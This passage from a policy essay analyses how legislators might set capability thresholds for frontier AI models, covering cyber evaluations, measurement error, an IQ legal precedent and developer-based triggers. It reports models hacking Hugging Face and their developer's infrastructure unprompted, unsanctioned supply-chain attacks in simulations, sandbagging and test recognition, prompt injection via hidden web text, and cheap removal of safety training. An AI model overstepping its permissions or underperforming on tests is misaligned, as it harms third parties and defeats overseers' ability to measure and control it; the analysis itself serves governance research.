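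Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 81-fold rather than 18-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

Anthropic uses its capability index, which began rising faster with Claude Mythos Preview, to help judge aggregate progress. It takes time to confirm from an index that the rate of progress has doubled. On Epoch AI's scale, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the doubled rate would be 28. Over three months, the two rates produce gains of 3.5 and 7 points. If each score is uncertain by 3 points either way and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, which is more than the 3.5 points separating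 the two gains. After six months, the gains are 7 points apart, and the index is probably precise enough to distinguish the two rates.

A general score makes more sense here than it does for cyberattack or biology, because the fear is that AI will start improving faster at everything. But it measures the progress of a company or an industry rather than the skill of one model, and in November 2026 Anthropic reached different conclusions about the two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated 9 November and put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true. But a legal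 tier that sorts models would have had no model to put in it, even though the company had met the threshold.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its plan for this threshold consists mainly of security research, close logging of AI development, and outside review. The plan includes no automatic halt, although the policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit.

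### From a test result to a "Critical" rating

Test results translate more directly into tiers for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at Critical, the company's highest cyber rating, as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model at that level.

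The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the newer model's median run at 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

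Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about this one network. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, assuming the runs are independent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). More runs could narrow that range further, but AISI would need to test the model on more networks to learn how it does on them.

The test conditions, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, matter as much as the score. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but does not reflect public use. Several defects in the network made the attack easier: it had automated protection but no security staff or AI to respond to an attack, one built-in Windows protection was off, the systems lacked the latest patches, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had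 intended. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

The next table compares OpenAI's description of a Critical model with what Zero Energy could show.

| Part of the description | Evidence from Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws | AISI had planted no way in, and the models found their own |
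| In many systems | One network, with repeated attempts |
| That are well protected | Hardened, but with no active defenders and a set-up error |
| Without a person guiding each step | The models received an objective and nothing else |

The last part has the strongest support. The first is a little weaker than it looks, because a way in that nobody planted may still be a known flaw. "Many systems" needs other evidence, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and the model's success rate on challenges classed as hard was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "Elite".

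AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That seems right given all the evidence, especially since wrongly withholding the rating could do far more harm than adding some unnecessary safeguards. Zero Energy alone would not have been enough to settle the question, and it did not determine the rating in practice, because OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra three months earlier and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November.

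The rating leads to more safeguards, not to a ban on release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and the model had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests from users who seem high-risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the wider system, in which the company contains models during research, monitors them closely in internal use, and guards against misuse after release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a system depends on such safeguards and how developers test them. A capability threshold measures only how much the safeguards have to hold back, not whether someone can misuse the system.

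### Whether weak skills limit the harm

A threshold for one skill ignores the model's other skills, so a developer could object that it is too strict. Morris and colleagues observed that catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. Suppose an attack takes both technical skill and planning, and a model gets the technical part right 90% of the time but the planning only 10%. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.1, or 9% of the time. Perfect technical skill would raise that only to 10%.

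Now suppose the model works with a human partner who has the opposite strengths and weaknesses and would also succeed 9% of the time alone. If each does the part they are good at, the attack succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Another model or a purpose-built program could also supply the missing skill. A model's weakness therefore protects the public only while an attacker cannot get that skill elsewhere.

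Uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, are directly relevant to setting these thresholds. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with the model scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. That same year, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices did actual laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

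The two results fit together if a model can supply knowledge but not hands-on skill. Novices lacked that skill, so the knowledge helped them little, though they did somewhat better with AI on most of the individual tasks and a modest benefit is possible. A trained technician would already have that skill, so the novice trial is much less reassuring about a competent team. Both trials also used models from 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

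People don't always make up for a model's weaknesses, either. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than consultants without it on the case beyond the model's ability. The 81% above is a best case, in which the person and the model each defer to the other at the right times. Nobody has published an equivalent figure from Zero Energy for the Astra models, because AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

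Weak links can hold a model back when it works alone. Attacking The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network, takes 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In AISI's first test, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but finished the attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have had to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%, so a small improvement can remove the protection that weak links provide.

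Weaknesses unrelated to an attack offer no protection against it. GPT-6 Astra was unreliable on the elementary visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, but it solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability is stronger when the danger is the model acting against its developer's wishes, because there may be no person helping it to make up for what it lacks. Anthropic's policy lets a developer's early case against such sabotage rely heavily on what the model cannot do. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic's first claim about sabotage is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A developer who relies on this argument has to be able to measure those capabilities, and the report lists the possibilities that they are stronger than Anthropic believes and that models recognise tests more often than it expects.

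Poor judgement, by contrast, makes a strong skill more dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models hacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to target it, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model with equally poor judgement but little hacking skill would probably have done no damage.

In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. This doesn't necessarily mean its judgement is worse, because a more skilful model has more opportunities to overstep. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards when they reached Hugging Face, so neither finding shows how often such accidents would happen in ordinary use. But both show that such accidents can happen without a malicious user or a model with very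 broad abilities.

Poor planning could therefore justify lighter duties for model B only if the sole worry were that it might act alone, and only if its developer kept testing whether its planning had improved. A tendency to ignore limits should never count in a model's favour, though it might lower the model's general score if it were treated as another weakness.

### Harms missing from the list and tests that models outgrow

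Separate thresholds cover only the harms someone thought to list. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so model B's skill at them would not by itself cross any threshold, although its skill at biology might. Anthropic does not intend the policy to be comprehensive and has other rules on misuse. Google and the EU Code list harmful manipulation, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for it. A model exceptional at manipulation but ordinary at everything else could be in a strict class at one company but not at another.

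One reply is to require developers to search for new harms as well as test for known ones. The Code obliges its signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain how the company chose which threats to assess. These requirements help with risks that somebody already suspects. For risks that nobody suspects yet, drafters can at least let the regulator add a domain after the first warning, without new legislation.

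Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, and GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Claude Mythos Preview had already defeated two earlier AISI networks, the second in 3 of 10 attempts.

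This is less of a problem for a threshold than for an index. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator needs a test that separates models on either side of it, and Zero Energy does separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can no longer show how far past the threshold a model is, which becomes a problem when a framework needs a higher one. OpenAI's current framework has no rating above Critical, so further progress in hacking would not trigger any new class of safeguards.

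### Thresholds that are hard to test

A threshold can describe the right danger but be worded in a way that nobody can test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the lower of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds vague. It also objected that this threshold required automation, because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could automate their work. It said the higher threshold, Critical, sounded extremely high. Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework.

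Another difficulty is that Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons can't be tested directly. It depends on whether a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. No responsible tester can run that experiment from beginning to end, so testers have to measure parts of the work and infer the rest. The policy sensibly uses a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the comparison doesn't shift as AI improves. Under the EU Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, the baseline is the most advanced models, so it rises as they improve.

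Developers have found a practical way to deal with doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is to report on the risk without waiting to be sure. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, more than three weeks before the company concluded that the model had reached that level.

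A statute could use the same standard and impose some duties once a developer can no longer rule out that a model has the dangerous capability. The developer would then bear the burden of a vague threshold and have a reason to support better tests. A larger number of harmless models would enter the tier, so the first duties should be easy to lift.

### Developers judging their own models

Under the company frameworks, the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. People inside a company can also lose influence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July.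 OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI research and for new weapons this year, as its models were becoming much stronger. A developer that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it may have learned something about the danger or may want to avoid the consequences, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

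Developers can answer that they know their models best and have reached conclusions against their own interests. For example, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating before AISI's report, and in 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. This candour counts in the companies' favour, but it is voluntary and hardest to maintain when a rating would delay an important product.

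Outside checks are a better answer, and they are increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that staff from four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. But Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, and its officers, its board or the trust that oversees the company decide whether the omissions are that serious. The policy also does not make clear whether November's finding, which rested on future models, puts any current model past the threshold. The trust can request a review even if these conditions are not met.

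AISI's test came closer to independence. AISI, a government body, designed the network with an outside security firm, ran the models itself and published the flaws in its set-up. But it needed a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, which only OpenAI could provide. A law that relies on such tests should give testers a right of access to such versions.

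## Combining the measures into a tier and placing the line

After testers score a model on each dangerous skill, the drafter still has to turn those scores into one legal decision about whether the model is in the tier. The same scores can put a model in the tier or leave it out, depending on how the rule combines them, where it sets the line and how it treats measurement error.

### Four rules and the same few models

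Suppose a legislature fears cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model becomes dangerous once it scores 2 in either skill. Of the four imaginary models, A scores 1 on every skill and D scores 3 on every skill. B scores 3 on the two feared skills and −1 on visual reasoning and planning, and C scores the reverse. A, B and C therefore have the same average, 1. A good rule would put only B and D in the tier.

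| Rule | A | B | C | D | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 or more | Out | Out | Out | In | Misses B |
| 2 or more in every skill | Out | Out | Out | In | Misses B |
| 2 or more in any listed dangerous skill | Out | In | Out | In | None |
| Two stages: test models that average 0.5 or more, then apply the "any" rule | Tested, out | In | Tested, out | In | None |
| Two stages: test models that average 1.5 or more, then apply the "any" rule | Untested | Untested | Untested | In | Misses B |

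The "every" rule is the worst choice for uneven models. Each skill the drafter adds to the list gives a dangerous model another test it might fail, and one failure keeps it out of the tier. Requiring every skill makes sense for a driving licence, because a driver who can steer but can't see is unsafe, but not for a tier aimed at dangerous skills.

The "any" rule places all four models correctly, but only because the list contains the right two skills. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a broader version that rates an AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its intended use and safety record, then assigns the highest tier that any of the four indicates. Its tiers decide who may use a system, not what its developer must do, but the rule works the same way. Under it, C might also reach the top tier, because a model that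 plans so well could act for long periods without supervision. That is correct if the legislature is worried about AI systems escaping control, but unnecessary if it is worried only about weapons. A longer list can put more models in the top tier, so each entry needs its own justification.

An "any" rule also gives no weight to near misses. A model that scores 1.9 at both cyberattack and biology stays out of the tier, while one that scores 2 at cyberattack and 0 at biology is included. If a particular attack needs two skills together, the drafter can add a lower line for the pair.

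The main reason for having two stages is that testing every model on every dangerous skill would be expensive. The first stage uses a number that is cheap to obtain to select which models to test, and the second uses the results for each skill to set the duties.

In the last row of the table, the filter misses B, so nobody tests it. Suppose the filter sends 90% of dangerous models to testing and the tests catch 90% of those. Together they catch 81% of dangerous models. If a second, independent route into testing, such as designation by the regulator, would alone pick up 70% of dangerous models, the two routes together miss only 3% (0.1 × 0.3), and the rule catches about 87%.

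After testing, the regulator should receive the separate results rather than a total. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports one entry for each stage of misuse. One entry has to include both how often the model complies with dangerous requests and how harmful its answers are when it does. Without the compliance rate, a reader couldn't distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. Separate results also let the law match duties to capabilities, so a model that scores high only on cyberattack doesn't need filters against questions about biological viruses.

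### Placing the line when scores contain errors

A measured score is the true value plus some error, and the standard error describes the typical size of that error. Suppose the line is at 2 and a model measures 1.8 on a test with a standard error of 0.5. The line is then (2 − 1.8) / 0.5, or 0.4 standard errors, above the measured score. If errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 34% chance that its true value exceeds 2.

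Knowing how other models score changes this figure. If models' true scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a measured 1.8 is more likely to come from a true score of 1.5 than from one of 2.1, because more models are near 1.5. The best estimate of the true score falls to 1.8 / 1.25, or 1.44, and the chance that it exceeds 2 falls to about 11%. A regulator should be wary of this correction, because the scores of ordinary models are a poor guide to a model that was trained specially for the skill.

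To allow for error, the drafter can place the line below the level where danger begins. Suppose the drafter wants to catch 95% of models whose true score is exactly 2. With a standard error of 0.5, the line has to be at 2 − 1.645 × 0.5, or 1.18. Model A, whose true score is 1, would then land above the line in about 36% of tests. If testers halve the standard error to 0.25, the line can rise to 1.59, and A lands above it less than 1% of the time. Better tests therefore reduce both kinds of mistake.

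Averaging four independent runs halves the standard error, but it only reduces error that varies by chance. If the testers gave the model poor tools, all four runs will underrate it by a similar amount.

The "any" rule also makes false alarms more likely with each added test. If four independent tests each flag 5% of harmless models, 18.5% of harmless models (1 − 0.95⁴) will be flagged at least once. That share is lower if the tests tend to flag the same harmless models, and it falls to 5% if they always do.

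A drafter could bring the total false-alarm rate down to 5% by raising the line on each test, but the tests would then miss many more models that are strong in one skill. Suppose a harmless model has a true score of 1 on all four tests, each with a standard error of 0.5. A line at 1.82 gives a 5% false-alarm rate on each test, and a line at 2.12 gives 5% across all four. A model whose true score is 2 in one skill would exceed the lower line on that skill's test 64% of the time, but the higher line only 41% of the time. A drafter usually does better to keep the lower line and follow an alarm with a more careful test before imposing heavy duties.

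The first-stage filter also reduces false alarms. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, of which 5 are dangerous. Testing them all would produce false alarms for about 36 of the 195 harmless ones. If the filter sends only 40 models to be tested, including all 5 dangerous ones, testing would produce only six or seven false alarms.

### A legal precedent: the IQ line in death-penalty cases

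American courts have argued for years over a legal cutoff based on one ability score. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide, within limits, who qualifies. Many states set the cutoff at an IQ of 70, two standard deviations below the average of 100.

Florida treated 70 as a strict limit, so a prisoner who scored 71 could not present any other evidence of intellectual disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held this unconstitutional by five votes to four. The majority found that Florida had treated the score as conclusive, when experts would also consider how a person copes with daily life, and had ignored the test's margin of error. A score of 71 means, with 95% confidence, that the true score is between 66 and 76.

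The ruling did not abolish numerical lines. Freddie Lee Hall, the prisoner, did not challenge states that used a strict line of 75, which already includes a margin of five points. A drafter of an AI tier can likewise build the margin into the line, or keep the line and hear other evidence about models close to it.

Twelve years later, the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) raised the question of how to combine several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. The table shows the results of applying different methods to these scores. Calculating the composite requires assuming a correlation between the tests, while the other figures follow directly from the scores and the margin of error of the test on which he scored 72.

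| Method | Result | 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 | No |
| Lowest score | 72 | No |
| Lower end of the lowest score's margin of error | 69 | Yes |

The composite is lower than the average because it is rarer to score far below 100 on five tests than on one. If the tests correlated at only 0.65, the composite would be 70.1. A drafter who combines test scores for AI models would also get a result that depends on correlations somebody has to estimate.

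A federal appeals court first ruled for Smith using the method in the last row. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 for clarification, and the appeals court replied that it had considered all the scores together with expert testimony. On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal, so the ruling that Alabama can't execute Smith stands. The Court didn't decide how courts should combine scores, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* lists the question as still unresolved.

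The separate opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court are more useful to a drafter than the dismissal. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the method in the last row "flagrantly unsound". He imagined a defendant with twelve scores, five of them 100, five in the nineties, one in the eighties and one 71. Under that method, the court would have to consider further evidence because of the 71. He preferred a composite, which usually has a smaller error than any one test, or else the median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that no legislature or appeals court seemed to have required any particular formula, and that experts disagree about the statistics.

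Alito also argued that most errors in IQ tests lower the score, since people may be tired, anxious or unwilling to try. This is at least as true of AI models, which can score too low because they refuse, have poor tools or too little time, or were trained to underperform. A high score is harder to get by accident, unless the model has already seen the answers. It therefore makes sense to use the model's result under the most effective test conditions, averaged over several runs. Taking the highest single run would overstate the model's ability, because the best of four runs, each with a standard error of 0.5, is on average about 0.5 above the true value.

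The analogy fails in two ways. An execution can't be reversed, so doubt about the score should favour the prisoner. With AI, wrongly including a model in the tier is easier to correct than missing one, so at the first stage a model should be included if there is doubt. Legal definitions of intellectual disability are also "every" rules, generally requiring low intellectual functioning, difficulty coping with daily life, and an onset before adulthood, whereas a tier for dangerous models needs an "any" rule.

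IQ tests are also much better understood than tests of dangerous AI skills. One widely used adult IQ test has an average standard error of 2.16 points, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The AI tests have no comparable record, and a model's score can change greatly with the software around it. Finally, Hall's case rests on the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, which gives AI developers no rights. A court reviewing an AI regulator's decision might still find it unreasonable to treat 1.99 and 2.01 differently when the test can't distinguish them.

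### Regulating the developer

A drafter can avoid much of this by not scoring models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the trigger for regulation should usually be a property of the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

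One of their arguments applies directly to tests of dangerous skills. If finding such a skill brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A company already covered because of its spending gains nothing by not looking. This is a good reason to base the duty to test on a number that is easy to measure rather than on a dangerous test result.

Another argument for placing duties on the company is that uneven models can work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might fall below the line alone, but the two together could reach it. Duties on the company can cover the combination, as well as risks that no model's score reflects, such as an employee stealing a secret algorithm. The regulator also doesn't have to decide when a modified model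 counts as a new one, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and recombine their models.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splitting to be obvious among the few companies at the frontier. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers, and admit they have no very good solution for models behind the frontier.

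In the example, a company that spends $3 billion a year would be covered even if it made only model A, and one that spends $200 million would be exempt even if it made B. A developer trigger is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must search for dangerous skills and protect their systems, but it can't identify which model needs safeguards against cyberattack. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider hybrids, such as covering the whole company once it has trained a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

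Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they submitted in their own names, they favored thresholds that combine compute with other measures over thresholds based on the developer. They argued that the special risks of these models come from the models themselves, and that their developers vary considerably. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which weakens the case for relying on compute at that level. For the first stage, a law can use both measures, requiring testing if either the company's spending or the model's compute passes a threshold. This would cover an efficient model from a large company and a huge model from a new one.

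### Counting users

A trigger can also depend on how widely people use a model, as one of the EU's criteria for designation does. Such a trigger suits harms that grow with the number of users. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of hidden text on web pages that tricks AI agents into revealing private information. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, such an attack could do enormous damage even if the model is not exceptionally capable.

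For weapons and cyberattacks, the number of users is a poor measure of risk because one capable attacker may be enough to cause harm. The number is also known only after release. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, when the number of customers was irrelevant. *Beyond Training* compares existing laws that use compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. A drafter can fill this gap at the second stage by requiring tests with as large a compute budget as a serious attacker could afford.

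### What experts want from a threshold

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
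| Conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different capabilities need different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Compute should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
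| Thresholds should be numerical, at least as ranges | 0.62 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These answers fit a two-stage rule quite well, though the experts were less enthusiastic about numbers than legislators seem to be. They disagreed about using compute as a filter. Experts from private companies leaned slightly against it (−0.17), while the rest supported it (0.79).

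The survey can't show that thresholds are a good idea, because it didn't include that question. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The experts answered in September and October 2024, when reasoning models had only just appeared, and some would probably trust compute even less today.

Arnold and Bernardo defend thresholds against the complaint that they are arbitrary by comparing them to speed limits, which governments set even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. This is a good answer to objections about the exact position of a line, but a weaker defence of a bad measure. A limit based on the price of the car would be a poor rule wherever the line was drawn, whereas speed contributes directly to the danger of a crash and the police can measure it accurately.

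### How a developer might shape a profile to stay below the line

Companies respond to whatever a law measures. The experts in the survey mostly agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much harm this does depends on the rule for combining the measures.

Suppose a tier covers models that average 1 or more over the four skills. B averages exactly 1. Its developer can neglect visual reasoning until that score falls from −1 to −1.4. The average then drops to 0.9, and B leaves the tier with its dangerous skills intact. Under an "any" rule, the developer would have to bring both the cyberattack and biology scores below 2. If it really reduces those skills, for example by removing dangerous texts from the training data, the law has achieved its purpose. Drafters should aim for a rule that developers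 can escape only by making their models safer.

A developer might also hide a skill by training the model to refuse requests for it, without removing the skill itself. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computation. If outsiders can download and retrain a model, testers should retrain it too to see whether the skill comes back.

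Selective reporting takes even less effort. Suppose a model's true score at cyberattack is 2.4, the line is at 2, and the standard error is 0.5. The model would score below the line on 21% of tests. A developer that runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest score has about a 70% chance of reporting one below the line (1 − 0.79⁵). The law should therefore require developers to register tests in advance and report every run. Courts have faced a version of this problem too. Hall had nine IQ results, but the sentencing court excluded the only two below 70 for evidentiary reasons.

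A company could also seek a lower tier by describing a powerful model as a teaching tool. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, the stated purpose can raise a model's tier but can't lower it below the one its capabilities indicate. They treat compute similarly, so a large training run can raise the tier but a small one can't lower it. Drafters could apply the same principle to any proxy that a developer controls.

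### Who measures, and how often

Toh and Jain describe three ways to assign tiers. Developers can classify their own models, which is quick but gives outsiders no independent check. A legislature can write the thresholds into law, which has more authority but is slow and crude. They recommend the third, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies the results. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system has crossed a threshold.

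Independent testing takes time, and a developer may gain from delay. Toh and Jain would let the regulator place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing safety evidence, which gives the developer a good reason to cooperate. This could be a heavy burden for a small company if outside testers are scarce, so the provisional duties should be ones it can afford.

Models should be tested repeatedly, not just once before release. The surveyed experts favoured testing before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). Support for testing before training was much lower (0.46). A low score at one stage offers limited reassurance because abilities can appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²²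 operations. The law should also require a new test after a large amount of reinforcement learning or a major change to the model's tools, even if the developer keeps the model's old name.

### Moving the line

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They point out that the final version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have updated its scope only for inflation. Legislators hesitate to let an agency update a law's scope because the agency might surprise companies, extend the law far beyond its purpose, or lack the expertise to choose well.

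They suggest fairly ordinary remedies. The law can set a date for regular reviews, say which evidence the agency must consider, require notice and public comment, and pay for experts. A purpose clause can limit where the agency may move the line. For example, it could allow the agency to add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially increase a named risk. The phrase "in at least one domain" lets the agency reach uneven models, such as a specialist like B.

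The parts of a two-stage rule should be updated at different rates. The compute or spending filter needs frequent review, because training becomes cheaper and more efficient. Tests need replacing when models become too capable for them. The level of skill that counts as dangerous should change much less often, and only when the danger has changed, for instance because hospitals or software companies have better defences.

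Models should also be able to leave the tier. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has gone months without contributing to the risk in question, or that people no longer use. New test results should count for more than a clean record, which is weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

### A checklist for judging a draft tier

1. Which harm is the tier for? Every score in the trigger should bear on that harm.
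2. What happens to models A, B, C and D? If B escapes because it is bad at something irrelevant, the combination rule is wrong.
3. Which dangerous models would the first-stage filter miss? The regulator needs another way to reach specialised models and small developers.
4. How large is the standard error near the line? The draft should say whether doubt puts a model in the tier or leaves it out.
5. How many tests can raise an alarm? Someone should have estimated the share of harmless models that would set off at least one.
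6. Can the developer and the regulator both bring other evidence when a score is close to the line?
7. What is the cheapest way for a developer to get below the line, and would it make the model any safer?
8. Under what conditions do testers measure the model? The draft should fix the tools, effort and number of attempts, and say how to count refusals.
9. Who runs the tests, and does the regulator see every run, including those the developer would rather discard?
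10. When does a model need a new test?
11. Who can change the filter, the tests and the danger level, how quickly, and within what limits?
12. Do the duties match the skill that triggered them, and can the regulator lift them if the alarm was false?
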